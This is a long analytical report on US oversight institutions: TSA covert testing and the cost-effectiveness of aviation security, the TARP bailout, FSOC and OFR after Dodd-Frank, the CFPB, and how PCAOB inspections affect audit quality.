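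The inspector general tested checkpoints again in 2017. The results were classified, and the only public figure comes from an unnamed source. *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) reports that the source, asked whether the failure rate was 80 percent, replied, "You are in the ballpark." The source also called this an improvement on 2015, which may be true. But without knowing how many tests were run and with what items, nobody outside the government can tell how much of the difference came from better screening.

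### When the tests themselves are unreliable

TSA runs far more tests than the inspector general, but for years the results were too favorable. In 2015 an outside contractor repeated tests that TSA's local staff had been running at 40 airports, and the screeners did worse. The screeners had probably recognized the local testers. Zenko notes that officials at seven of ten airports had trouble finding testers the screeners did not know. Headquarters also neither required airports to act on the lessons from the tests nor tracked whether they did.

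TSA redesigned its covert testing program in 2016. Its Inspection office began choosing airports at random and hired statisticians to design the tests. It told the local director about the tests only just before they started, and left after a single round because word spreads quickly between checkpoints. It ran 280 tests of one scenario, four times as many as the 2015 result was based on. GAO judged that the new method produced sound information.

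The other office, Security Operations, still used local staff but sent teams from headquarters to repeat some of their tests. If screeners caught many more items when local colleagues tested them, the local tests were probably flawed. GAO compared about 15,600 results from fiscal year 2017 and the first half of 2018. The local and headquarters results agreed closely enough to meet TSA's standard for checked baggage, but not for checkpoints. The office also chose what to test mainly by professional judgment, without using TSA's assessments of the most likely attacks.

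Even good covert tests do little for security if nobody fixes the weaknesses they reveal. TSA set up a process for fixing them in 2015. Its Inspection office submitted nine weaknesses over the next three years, and by September 2018 TSA had not formally resolved any of them. In some cases officials took up to seven months to decide which office should start work. GAO made nine recommendations, and TSA accepted them all.

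### The secret findings of 2025

In 2025 the inspector general's testers again found serious weaknesses at checkpoints, and questioned whether TSA's equipment could support recently relaxed screening rules. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that DHS classified a key finding as Top Secret and limited it to 13 people, none of them TSA leaders. As a result, TSA could not discuss the problem with the auditors, even though it had to fix it.

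Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem told Congress that her department had carried out all the recommendations. On 4 March 2026, four months after his final report, Inspector General Joseph Cuffari wrote to TSA that he had received no evidence of this. Two days earlier, he had complained to congressional committees that DHS had "systematically obstructed" his office. His list of blocked requests included data for two audits of TSA.

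DHS and TSA called the report misleading and said they had made the recommended changes. They also cited more than 1,000 covert tests as evidence that the new rules were safe, according to IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning*. Their public defense relied on the number of tests, but that number is evidence of safety only if the screeners passed them.

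Classifying detection rates makes sense because they could help an attacker choose where and how to strike. But it also means voters cannot tell whether the agency has improved since 2017. In 2025 the secrecy went much further, and even the people who could have used the findings did not get to see them.

### Federal and private screeners

The 2001 law both put the government in charge of screening standards and made the screeners federal employees. Congress also ordered a two-year trial to find out whether private companies under federal supervision could match TSA's staff. The companies' performance had to be "equal to or greater" than that of federal screeners, according to DHS OIG's *Review of the TSA Passenger and Baggage Screening Pilot Program* (2004).

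Private screening survives on a small scale, at 20 airports including San Francisco, Kansas City and 17 small ones (Skores and Luhby, 2026, *TSA security to be privatized at Tampa International Airport*). The companies' screeners follow TSA's procedures under its supervision and face its covert tests. The government therefore has the data to compare them directly with TSA's own screeners, but the public cannot see it. Even with the data, a comparison could mislead, because airports volunteer for the program and those that do may be better run.

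Supporters of private screening now argue mainly that it holds up better when government funding lapses. When DHS went without funding in 2026, TSA's employees missed almost $1 billion in pay and some stopped coming to work, while the contractors kept paying their staff. This is a real advantage, but it comes from the way Congress funds TSA, not from better screening. Congress could give federal screeners the same protection by guaranteeing their pay during a shutdown.

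The White House expected to save $52 million by moving small airports to private screening, only about 1.5 percent of what checkpoint screening cost in 2016. Everett Kelley, the president of the screeners' union, said contract workers would earn less than TSA officers under a planned expansion, according to NPR's *TSA's New 'Gold+' Program To Boost Private Security Screening*. Kelley wants to keep his members' jobs, but if he is right, some of the saving would come from lower wages, and TSA's morale had improved after a large pay rise in 2023. Chris McLaughlin, who runs Dallas Fort Worth airport, told Congress that federal screening works well there and private screening works well in San Francisco.

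The expansion, called Gold+, would also have let contractors buy and run the scanning equipment. According to Afar's *TSA's Plan to Privatize Security Was Quietly Canceled*, three airports signed up to explore it, but TSA canceled it after three months, on 24 August 2026, without giving a specific reason. Vasile's *TSA Scraps 'Gold+'* (2026) reports that the agency plans to "evolve" the existing program instead.

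Whether screeners work for TSA or a contractor probably matters less than their procedures, equipment and supervision, which TSA controls at both kinds of airport. If so, Congress could have imposed stricter standards on the existing contractors in 2001 and avoided most of the rush to recruit. However, the public knew that the hijackers had just passed private screeners and boarded four planes, and few legislators would have wanted to defend keeping the contractors.

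### Break-even analysis

To judge whether a security measure is worth its cost, an analyst would like to know how often terrorists would attack without it. Nobody knows this. Break-even analysis avoids the problem by calculating how frequent attacks would have to be for the measure to pay for itself:

Attacks needed per year = annual cost / (loss per attack × share of risk removed)

Suppose a program costs $5 billion a year and would stop half of all attacks, each of which would otherwise cause $20 billion of damage, counting deaths as well as property. The program breaks even if there would be 5 / (20 × 0.5) = 0.5 attacks a year without it, or one every two years. A decision-maker who expects attacks to be rarer than that should spend the money on something else.

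This formula counts only attacks that would succeed without the measure. It excludes plots that the FBI would have broken up anyway and bombs that would have failed to explode. For the measure to break even, the number of attempts would therefore have to be higher than the break-even figure, often several times higher.

### Doors, air marshals and checkpoints

Mark Stewart, an engineer, and John Mueller, a political scientist, have applied this kind of analysis to aviation security for almost two decades. Their early work compared two measures that the government expanded or introduced after 9/11: air marshals, armed officers who travel undercover on some flights, and hardened cockpit doors. According to the abstract, reproduced in Infowarrior's *Cost-Benefit Analysis of US Aviation Security*, the marshals cost $180 million per life saved and the doors $800,000. US regulators usually accept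 costs of between $1 million and $10 million per life saved.

Boing Boing's *Using cost-benefit to evaluate aviation security* (2008) quotes the estimates behind this gap. The doors reduced the risk by 16.67 percent for $40 million a year, and the marshals by 1.67 percent for $900 million. The study assumed that about 300 people a year would die without the security measures, equivalent to an attack on the scale of 9/11 every ten years. If such an attack would happen only once a century, the doors would cost $8 million per life saved, which is still acceptable, and the marshals $1.8 billion. The marshals would be worth the money only if attacks were far more common than the study assumed.

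In *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, Stewart and Mueller (2013) calculated how often an attack like 9/11 would have to be likely for three security measures to justify their cost. Air marshals, at $1.2 billion a year, would break even only if more than two attacks a year would otherwise succeed. Arming pilots would pay for itself at one such attack in 50 years. Light barriers that protect the cockpit while its door is open would do so at one in 200 years, since fitting them to every US airliner would cost $13.5 million a year. Stewart and Mueller suggested buying the barriers, doubling the budget for armed pilots and cutting the budget for marshals by three quarters.

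The relevant threat for checkpoints is a passenger with a bomb. Stewart and Mueller (2018), in *Risk and economic assessment of U.S. aviation security for passenger-borne bomb attacks*, model 18 obstacles to such an attack, from police work to the chance that the plane survives the explosion. They estimate that checkpoint screening stops 30 percent of the attackers who reach it and costs $3.5 billion a year. In their model, the 18 obstacles together defeat 93.1 percent of attempts by a well-organized group.

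If checkpoints stopped nobody, the other obstacles would still defeat 90.1 percent of attacks. With a checkpoint detection rate of 5 percent, close to the 2015 test result, the figure is 90.6 percent. Flights can therefore be fairly safe even when covert test results are terrible. But without effective checkpoints, an attacker's chance of success would still rise by more than 40 percent, from 6.9 to 9.9 percent.

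These inputs also give a rough break-even point for screening. If a bombing caused $20 billion of damage, screening would break even at 3.5 / (20 × 0.3), or about 0.6 otherwise successful attacks a year. Since the other obstacles would defeat nine attempts in ten, that means about six attempts a year. If the damage reached $200 billion, the highest estimate for 9/11 cited in the 2013 study, screening would break even at one attempt every 20 months. Known attempts on US-bound flights, such as those in 2001 and 2009, have been much less frequent than either rate. On these assumptions, screening looks like poor value unless it is the reason attempts are so rare.

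The estimates of effectiveness are the weakest part of all this work. Few data exist on how often each measure would stop a real attack, so Stewart and Mueller chose phrases such as "probably not" and converted them into percentages (25 percent for "probably not"). They also assumed that the measures work independently, although passengers might be slower to tackle an attacker if they thought an air marshal was on board. They respond that halving or doubling most of the estimates hardly changes the overall protection. This is true of the measures combined, but halving the estimated effect of a single measure doubles its break-even point.

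A cautious government might also accept a poor return to avoid a catastrophe. Their earlier work found that a very risk-averse decision-maker might well keep the air marshals even if the chance of an attack was only 1 percent a year. They regard that much caution as almost unknown elsewhere in government.

### Deterrence

TSA's defenders can reply that covert tests miss the main benefit of screening, because testers are never deterred. Suppose a checkpoint deters three out of four would-be attackers but catches only 5 percent of those who try. Of 100 would-be attackers, 25 would try and about 24 would get through. The checkpoint would have prevented about 76 attacks, even though a covert test would show a 95 percent failure rate.

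The reply is correct, and it also affects the break-even calculation. When Stewart and Mueller add rough estimates of deterrence for all the measures, the overall reduction in risk rises from 93 to more than 98 percent. But these estimates are also judgments. Nobody can count the people who considered an attack and gave up, though interviews with captured plotters could give some idea of what deters attackers.

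Deterrence is also a better argument for having checkpoints than for accepting bad ones. It depends on what attackers believe about their chances, and since June 2015 anyone could read that screeners had missed 67 of 70 items. Still, as of 2018, no terrorist attack on a US airliner had succeeded since 2001. Perhaps even a small risk of arrest discourages a group that has spent months on a plot. Few people may have been trying, or locked cockpits and police informers may have discouraged them more than the checkpoints did. Some people who gave up on airliners may also have chosen another target, such as a railway station, in which case screening moved part of the harm instead of preventing it.

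Deterrence does not justify any particular budget either. Air marshals travel undercover, so a would-be hijacker cannot tell whether they are on one flight in five or one in twenty. If the fear of meeting a marshal keeps hijackers away, a much smaller force might deter them almost as well.

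## Financial bodies created after 2008: emergency funds, a council and a research office

The Treasury's Office of Financial Stability, which ran the bank rescue of 2008, expected to need up to 200 staff, whereas TSA had to hire tens of thousands before it could do its job. The office had invested more than $150 billion before it had a quarter of that number. To prevent another crisis and protect borrowers, Congress created permanent bodies in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, including the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), the Office of Financial Research (OFR) and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The rescue office finished its work at a far lower cost than analysts first expected, while the permanent bodies have struggled to keep or use their powers.

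### A rescue run by 48 people

The Treasury sent Congress a draft law for the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) on 20 September 2008, and the president signed an expanded version on 3 October. GAO found that the office in charge had about 48 staff by 21 November, only five of them permanent. Government Executive's *Treasury increases bailout staffing, but still faces hurdles* (2009) reports that the office had 90 staff by late January but needed 131, and that ethics rules and low pay slowed hiring. Both obstacles were hard to avoid because many people who knew how to value bank assets worked for banks or owned bank shares.

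Such a small office could invest so much because it relied on the banks' existing regulators, which did not require merging any agencies. A bank that wanted money applied to the federal agency that already examined it. The agency checked its own records and sent a recommendation to a Treasury committee, with a presumption of approval for banks with the best ratings.

The TARP office also hired contractors and paid most of them by the hour, the same arrangement that had put TSA at risk of cost overruns in 2002. GAO warned that such contracts need close supervision, which the office's 48 people could hardly provide. Still, running TARP cost $2.1 billion up to September 2023, according to GAO, or about half a percent of the money it paid out.

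### From buying assets to buying shares

Congress expected the Treasury to buy mortgages and mortgage-backed securities, which are bonds paid from pools of home loans. Banks held so many of these doubtful assets that they had almost stopped lending to one another. But the law let the Treasury buy any other financial instrument if the secretary consulted the chairman of the Federal Reserve, judged the purchase necessary for stability and told Congress in writing.

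The Treasury used this clause ten days after the signing. On 14 October it announced it would spend $250 billion on bank shares, and on 12 November it dropped its general plan to buy mortgage assets. It explained that share purchases were faster, which is plausible because officials would have had to price each mortgage asset before buying it. New capital also helps a bank absorb losses on anything it owns, whereas selling a bond at a fair price only exchanges one asset for another.

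The banks had to pay the Treasury a dividend of 5 percent a year for five years and 9 percent after that, so they had a reason to buy the shares back. The Treasury also received warrants, which are rights to buy more shares later at a set price, so taxpayers would gain if the banks recovered.

Broad language in the Homeland Security Act led to years of disputes over personnel rules, while in the TARP law it let the Treasury replace its main plan within two weeks. But buying bank shares instead of home loans gave the government less power over mortgages. If the Treasury had owned the loans, it could have reduced borrowers' payments itself. As a shareholder without ordinary voting rights, it had only the banks' general promise to work on easing loan terms, and GAO found that officials had not decided how to check whether the banks kept that promise.

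### The final cost

The Congressional Budget Office estimates that TARP paid out $444 billion and lost $31 billion (CBO 2024). The table omits a $1 billion program for community lenders that roughly broke even.

| Use of the money | Paid out ($ billion) | Result for the government ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in banks (main program) | 205 | Gain of 16 |
| Extra help for Citigroup and Bank of America | 40 | Gain of 8 |
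| American International Group (AIG), an insurer | 68 | Loss of 15 |
| Car industry | 80 | Loss of 12 |
| Investment partnerships | 19 | Gain of 3 |
| Mortgage relief | 31 | Cost of 31 |

CBO at first expected a cost of $356 billion, according to HousingWire's *COP and Treasury spar over TARP's final verdict*. The final figure was low, but the investments were risky because the financial system was precarious when the Treasury made them. In a deeper recession, the same shares could have lost much more.

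Mortgage relief has the largest net cost because it was mostly grants that nobody had to repay. It was a weak part of the program by the amount spent. The Treasury first promised $50 billion and paid out $31 billion, a tenth of what it gave to financial institutions, although Congress had reduced the sum available. GAO counts more than 3.3 million homeowners who received help, or roughly $9,500 each. That count doesn't show how many would otherwise have lost their homes.

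The Congressional Oversight Panel, which the TARP law created, noted in its final report that the country had avoided a second Great Depression but gave TARP only part of the credit.

### Advice that the Treasury could refuse

The TARP law also created a special inspector general, so the program had much closer oversight than UKHSA did in its first year. But its overseers could not make the Treasury follow their advice.

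*Statement of Neil Barofsky* (2009), the inspector general's testimony to a House committee, describes a conflict of interest in one of the investment partnerships. The Treasury planned to give private fund managers public money to buy mortgage assets alongside private investors. Few people were trading these assets, so a manager's purchases could raise their price. A manager whose other funds held the same assets could therefore overpay with public money, then sell those funds' holdings at the higher price.

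Barofsky wanted a "wall" between the staff who invested the public money and those who ran each firm's other funds. The Treasury adopted many of his other suggestions but rejected this one, even though three of the nine chosen managers already worked behind similar walls in other rescue programs. The partnerships later made a profit for the government, but the managers could have made unfair gains in their private funds at the same time.

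The selection of managers also drew criticism. According to Fortune's *Watchdog flags Treasury for toxic asset confusion* (2010), Barofsky's office found that the Treasury had changed a requirement without telling applicants, which cut the pool of possible managers by 40 percent.

Barofsky and the Treasury also disagreed about whether banks should report what they did with TARP money. The Treasury called such reports "meaningless", because a bank that received $10 million and lent $10 million might have made the same loans anyway. Barofsky surveyed more than 360 recipients and found that most could describe how they had used or planned to use the money. Some said they would have stopped lending without it, while others had used it to buy other institutions or pay off debts. The answers were useful, but banks that had taken public money had a reason to say it had supported lending.

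### A council of existing regulators

Some of the worst failures of 2008 were at companies that were not banks, such as the investment firm Lehman Brothers and the insurer AIG. Federal regulators did not limit these companies' risks as strictly as they limited banks' risks, and no agency was responsible for watching the whole system. Some reformers wanted a single new regulator to do that, but Congress instead created a council of existing regulators.

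The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025) describes a council with ten voting members: the Treasury secretary (the chair), the heads of eight federal financial regulators and an independent insurance expert. Five more members, including three state regulators, have no vote. The council can recommend that an agency change its rules, but the agency may refuse.

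FSOC's strongest power is designation, which places a non-bank company under Federal Reserve supervision. The council can designate a company if trouble there could threaten the country's financial stability, by a two-thirds vote that must include the Treasury secretary's. The Federal Reserve must then set stricter standards for the company, for example on how much capital it holds to absorb losses.

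### The four designations

FSOC has designated four companies: AIG and GE Capital (General Electric's lending arm) in July 2013, the insurer Prudential in September 2013, and the insurer MetLife in December 2014. The last of these designations ended in October 2018.

GE Capital's case comes closest to what Congress intended. The company sold $272 billion of assets and reduced its short-term borrowing by 86 percent, and FSOC released it in June 2016. In a Treasury statement, Treasury Secretary Jack Lew called this proof that designation was "a two-way process". General Electric may also have had commercial reasons for the sales, so designation was not necessarily their only cause.

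MetLife fought its designation in court. It had met FSOC's staff 12 times and submitted more than 21,000 pages before the council voted 9–1 against it. In March 2016 Rosemary Collyer, a federal district judge, canceled the decision. Collyer (2016), in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, gives two reasons:

1. FSOC had departed from its own guidance without admitting it. The guidance of 2012 said that the council would consider how likely a company was to get into trouble, as well as how far the trouble would spread. For MetLife, the council assumed the trouble and examined only the consequences. The judge found that it had also abandoned its definition of a threat to financial stability.
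2. FSOC had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife.

On the first point, the council had a reasonable argument about the law. The legal test is whether distress at a company "could" threaten the system, so the council could arguably assume the distress. But an agency that changes its policy has to say so and explain why, and the council insisted that nothing had changed. It could have avoided this defeat by revising its guidance first.

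The second point was harder to foresee, because Collyer relied on a Supreme Court decision from 2015, the year after the council voted. The Federal Reserve had also not written the standards that MetLife would have to meet, so nobody could properly calculate their cost.

The government appealed. *MetLife Opinion Turns the Tables on FSOC*, a commentary by Dechert, a law firm that had supported MetLife's side in court, predicted that a new administration would probably be in office by the time the appeal was decided. The first Trump administration then dropped the appeal, and the case ended in January 2018, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *The last SIFI falls* (2018). No higher court had ruled on Collyer's reasoning.

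FSOC released AIG in September 2017 and Prudential in October 2018. Three regulators, including the heads of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the CFPB, voted against releasing AIG (Regulation Tomorrow, *Another SIFI designation falls*, 2017). Prudential's release is the hardest to explain from the public record, because the company's total assets had grown since its designation and the council blacked out much of its reasoning.

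None of the four designated companies ever had to meet the stricter standards. The Federal Reserve proposed them but never completed them, partly because it struggled to adapt bank rules to insurers.

### Why the members rarely act against one another

Each regulator on FSOC has an agency and an industry to protect. If the council publicly tells one of them to tighten its rules, it implies that the agency failed, and that agency's head will later vote on proposals affecting other members' industries. According to the Congressional Research Service, the SEC and the industry reportedly persuaded the council early on not to designate asset managers, the firms that invest money for pension funds and savers.

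FSOC has used its formal power to recommend new rules only once. In 2012 it put public pressure on the SEC by proposing changes to money market funds, which invest savers' money in short-term debt. The SEC's own chair had reportedly asked it to do this, because a majority of the other commissioners would not support reform. The SEC later adopted new rules.

Members have also never used the council's procedure for settling disputes over which agency should regulate something, perhaps because they cooperate well. But since 2020, smaller groups of members have worked outside the council on problems such as stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a constant value. They would have had less reason to do so if FSOC handled such matters effectively.

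A single regulator could act faster than a council, but it could also apply one mistaken view to the whole system. FSOC's design does not fully avoid that risk, because the Treasury secretary sets its agenda and can block a designation. The council made climate change a major subject under Janet Yellen and formed two committees on it. It disbanded both in September 2025 under Scott Bessent, and by March 2026 its agenda included a working group on household resilience, according to the minutes in FSOC (2026).

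### The research office

Congress created the Office of Financial Research (OFR) to give the Financial Stability Oversight Council better data. The office can write rules and issue subpoenas, but only to collect and standardize information, so it cannot order a bank to take less risk.

OFR's most distinctive product is its data on private repurchase agreements, or repos. In a repo, a firm sells a bond and promises to buy it back soon, often the next day, at a slightly higher price, so the deal works as a short loan secured by the bond. If lenders suddenly refuse to renew these loans, a firm can run out of cash overnight. Some repos pass through a central clearinghouse that keeps records, but OFR collects data on those made directly between two firms. Another agency would have to take over this work if OFR closed.

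OFR also led American adoption of legal entity identifiers, standard codes for companies. A regulator can use them to add up what one borrower owes many banks, even if each bank records the borrower's name differently. Much of OFR's other output is easier to replace, because the Federal Reserve and academics publish similar research on financial risks, and private companies issue the codes.

Congress tried to protect the office from political pressure by funding it through a levy on large banks instead of an annual vote, and by giving its director a six-year term. But no director has served a full term, and the post has had no permanent holder since 2022. In December 2025 Lincoln Foran was "performing the duties of the Director", according to the minutes in FSOC (2025).

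The levy has not given OFR a stable budget either, because the director sets the budget after consulting the Treasury secretary. OFR shrank under Steven Mnuchin, Treasury secretary in the first Trump administration, and then its budget roughly doubled between 2019 and 2024 to $119 million. For fiscal year 2026, the Treasury proposed cutting OFR's staff from 196 to 72, which would be the lowest number since its early years.

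In May 2025 the House also voted to cap the levy that funds OFR and FSOC at about $16 million a year, when the two together expected to spend $136 million. The cap did not become law. The arrangement thus protected OFR from yearly decisions in Congress but not from the administration it belonged to.

### The bank failures of 2023

In spring 2023, three of the four largest bank failures in American history occurred within weeks of each other, largely because interest rates had risen. When rates rise, old bonds lose value. If new bonds pay 5 percent, a ten-year bond that pays 2 percent is worth about $77 per $100 of face value. A bank can wait for the bond to be repaid in full, unless depositors withdraw their money first and it has to sell at a loss.

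FSOC described the risk in a text box on page 38 of its 2022 annual report, but the Congressional Research Service notes that regulators took no public action in response before the failures. FSOC deserves only modest credit for the warning, because its annual reports run to hundreds of pages and cover so many dangers that almost any crisis would match one of them.

FSOC could have done more with its existing powers. Its members included the agencies that supervised the failed banks, and it could have formally recommended that they act. The law also requires every voting member to state each year either that the government and industry are taking all reasonable steps to keep the system stable, or what else they should do. A member worried about interest rates could have said so in this statement. OFR could do less to prevent the failures, because it could supply data and analysis but had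 no authority over the banks.

### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

Congress gave the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) most of the powers that the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) lacks. The bureau can write binding rules on products such as mortgages and credit cards, examine large banks, and take companies to court. One director makes its decisions, and the Federal Reserve funds it. FSOC can overturn a CFPB rule by a two-thirds vote if the rule endangers the financial system, but it has never held such a vote.

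The CFPB's stronger powers also made it a more attractive target. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the president could dismiss its director at will, although the law had protected the director for a five-year term. In 2024 the Court upheld the bureau's funding arrangement, but a budget law in July 2025 cut the maximum it could draw from the Federal Reserve by almost half.

By then the new administration had used its control of the director's post. In February 2025 Russell Vought, the White House budget director, became the bureau's acting head and ordered its staff to stop most of their work. The administration then tried to dismiss most of the employees, and their union challenged the plan in court. Vought was still acting director in December 2025, when his deputy attended the FSOC meeting in his place.

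A single director could make the CFPB act quickly or, if hostile to its work, stop it just as quickly. FSOC's slow procedures offer some protection against a sudden halt, but the council rarely acts, so it has less work to protect.

### How powers granted in a crisis shrink

FSOC took almost two years after the Dodd-Frank Act to finish its rule on designation and another 15 months to designate its first companies. It voted on MetLife six years after the crisis, whereas the Treasury had started buying bank shares within weeks. The delay gave companies time to organize against the council and meant a court could overturn a decision before anyone had seen the new standards work.

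New appointees then changed the policy. In 2019 FSOC issued guidance that made designation a last resort and required the council to weigh the costs and assess how likely the company was to get into trouble. Collyer had faulted the MetLife decision on both points. FSOC removed the requirements in 2023. In March 2026 its members voted unanimously to propose a return to most of the 2019 version, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026). FSOC invited public comment on the proposal in *Authority To Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026).

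The council is not known to have tried to designate any company, even under the more permissive rules of 2023. CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), a review by the inspectors general who oversee the council's members, found that FSOC's designations committee did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required quarterly meetings. FSOC replied that it had selected no company for review and that other committees were watching for risks. The auditors accepted that the council was meeting its legal duties and suggested changing the charter to require meetings only when a company is under in-depth review.

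The council's defenders can argue that it no longer needs the power to designate companies. Mnuchin said in 2019 that the designated companies had reduced their risks. This is convincing for GE Capital, but the largest non-bank companies have generally grown since 2018, so the lack of designations is weak evidence that none of them is dangerous.

Changes of administration explain OFR's budget better than fading public attention does. The budget fell under Mnuchin, rose under Yellen more than a decade after the crisis, and then faced new cuts. If fading attention were the main cause, OFR should have shrunk steadily. Fading attention is still part of the explanation, since cuts are probably easier to make when few voters remember why an office exists.

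FSOC's power to designate companies that run payment, clearing and settlement systems has survived all these changes. It designated eight in 2012, including the one that guarantees trades in stock options, and all eight remain designated. These companies kept their existing regulators, faced requirements similar to the old ones, and in return gained access to Federal Reserve loans and accounts. Insurers such as MetLife faced a new federal supervisor and unfinished rules with no comparable benefit, so they had much more reason to fight designation.

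## Industry influence over new regulators in auditing and offshore drilling

MetLife fought its new supervisor in court, but an industry can also influence a regulator more quietly, because the regulator needs people who understand the business and the industry employs most of them. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 so that auditors would no longer judge one another's work. In 2010 the Interior Department broke up the Minerals Management Service (MMS), which both earned money from offshore drilling and regulated its safety. Both reforms weakened in 2026, when a man who had spent forty years at one of the largest audit firms became chairman of the PCAOB and the Interior Department put offshore leasing and safety back into one agency.

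### From peer review to inspection

Companies pay the auditors who check their accounts, which gives auditors a reason to overlook problems. Before 2002 the profession guarded against this mainly through peer review, in which one audit firm examined another's procedures. Reviewers had a reason to be lenient, because another large firm would later review them. Deloitte reviewed Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, and gave it a clean report. Andersen announced the result in January 2002, a month after Enron went bankrupt.

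The Sarbanes-Oxley Act replaced peer review of listed companies' auditors with inspections by the PCAOB's own staff. The companies being audited provide most of the PCAOB's funding. The SEC (2026) approved a fee of $306 million for 2026, of which public companies pay $280.3 million and brokers and dealers pay the rest.

The board inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller firms once every three years, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*. Inspectors choose a sample of each firm's audits, mostly ones they consider risky, and focus on the difficult parts, such as how the auditors tested the value of a bank's loans. They read the working papers, question the audit team and send written comments. The firm can reply before the board publishes its report.

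Part I.A of the report lists the most serious deficiencies, in which the auditors signed an opinion without enough evidence. For example, they might have accepted the sales forecast a company used to value a factory without checking it. Part I.B covers other breaches of standards and rules, and Part I.C covers possible breaches of independence rules, such as an auditor owning shares in a client.

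The PCAOB keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private unless the firm fails to fix them within 12 months. In March 2026 it published more of an earlier report because a firm had not fixed the problems in time (PCAOB, 2026). The rule gives firms a strong incentive to fix weak controls, but investors learn about them late or not at all.

### What a deficiency rate counts

The deficiency rate is the share of inspected audits that appear in Part I.A of the inspection report. In 2025 inspectors reviewed 64 of Deloitte's audits and listed three there, a rate of 5 percent. The PCAOB (2026) warns that a deficiency does not necessarily mean the client's accounts are wrong. For example, the auditors may have counted too little of a company's stock even though all of it was in the warehouse. An audit can also have faults in the parts inspectors did not examine.

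Inspectors deliberately look for audits likely to have problems, so the deficiency rate they report is not an estimate for all of a firm's audits. A firm might have 100 risky audits, of which 30 percent are deficient, and 900 ordinary ones, of which 5 percent are, giving an overall rate of 7.5 percent. Inspectors who chose 50 risky audits and 10 ordinary ones would expect to report a rate of about 26 percent. If they chose 10 risky audits and 50 ordinary ones the next year, the reported rate would fall to about 9 percent without any change in the firm's work.

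The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit profession, also cautions that inspection findings are not a comprehensive assessment of a firm (Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026)). That is correct, though the Center's members benefit if readers take bad results less seriously.

The table shows the combined rate for the four largest firms (the Big Four), which are Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. The figures up to 2024 come from Thomson Reuters, and the 2025 figure comes from *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026).

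| Year of inspection | Big Four deficiency rate (percent) |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 12 |
| 2021 | 16 |
| 2022 | 26 |
| 2023 | 26 |
| 2024 | 20 |
| 2025 | 8 |

Smaller firms do much worse. The average deficiency rate for all inspected firms was 46 percent in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024. In 2025 BDO and Grant Thornton, the next two largest firms, had rates of 34 and 33 percent. The board inspects audits of brokerage firms under a separate program. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports a rate of 66 percent for those audits, down from more than 75 percent the year before.

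### The fall in 2025

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the odds that random variation explains the latest fall at 1 in 14,000. The arithmetic is reasonable for about 250 audits a year, but it assumes that inspectors chose comparable audits in both years. The post argues that audit practice, inspection methods or the board's attitude must have changed, and criticizes the PCAOB for not explaining which.

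The firms may really have improved. They had been under heavy pressure since 2022, and their results started to recover in 2024. The acting chairman announced better preliminary results for 2025 before the SEC replaced most of the board in January 2026, so the new members can't be the only reason results improved.

But more lenient inspections can also lower the rate. According to a press report reposted by CAalley, the firms said privately that the rate had risen after the COVID-19 pandemic partly because inspectors were listing minor errors they would previously have let pass. Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* notes that the inspection program has changed along with the board. Inspectors were still looking for faults, however, since they found serious ones in a third of the audits they reviewed at BDO and Grant Thornton.

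TSA had a similar problem with covert tests run by its local staff, so it sent other testers to repeat some of them. The PCAOB could have one team of inspectors review random samples of audits from 2023 and 2025, using the same criteria for both. Until someone does this, the fall from 26 to 8 percent is weak evidence that audits improved by nearly that much.

### Studies of the effect on audits

Because of these problems, researchers who study the inspections often use other measures of audit quality. One is how often auditors issue going-concern opinions, which are warnings that a company may not survive the next year. Companies dislike these opinions, so an auditor who wants to please clients issues fewer.

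Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found in *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (2011) that more than 600 firms with fewer than 100 listed clients stopped auditing listed companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. These firms had worse records than those that stayed, both in reviews of their work and in following the PCAOB's rules. Their former clients then became more likely to receive going-concern warnings from their new auditors. The prospect of inspection probably drove some weak firms away, but the act also changed many other things, so inspection may explain only part of these changes.

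Phillip Lamoreaux made a cleaner comparison in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016). Foreign companies with shares listed in the United States need an auditor registered with the PCAOB, but some governments, including China's, did not let its inspectors in. Auditors in countries that allowed inspections issued going-concern opinions and reported serious weaknesses in their clients' internal controls more often than auditors in countries that refused. Their clients also showed fewer signs of earnings manipulation. The two groups had not differed noticeably before inspections began. Because governments decided whether to admit inspectors, bad audit firms could not simply opt out. Still, the countries that refused may have changed in other ways over the same years.

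In *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (2017), DeFond and Lennox followed the same audit firms over time. They found that when inspectors reported more faults in a firm's audits of internal controls, the firm went on to issue more negative opinions on clients' controls. Many of these opinions went to clients whose accounts did contain errors, which suggests the auditors had not just become more cautious with everyone. Audit fees also rose, so clients paid for at least some of the extra work.

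*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2020), by Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett, examines whether inspections of auditors made investors trust companies' figures more. If investors trust a company's figures more, its share price should move further when it reports unexpectedly high or low earnings. Inspections reached different auditors at different times, so the paper could compare companies before and after their auditors came under the new regime. Share prices did respond more strongly to earnings news afterwards. However, this measures investors' trust, which can rise even if audits hardly change.

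These studies are better evidence of an agency's effect than anything available for DHS or TSA, largely because some auditors stayed outside the inspection system and could serve as a comparison. But the studies mostly cover the PCAOB's first decade, so they cannot show how well inspectors were working in 2025.

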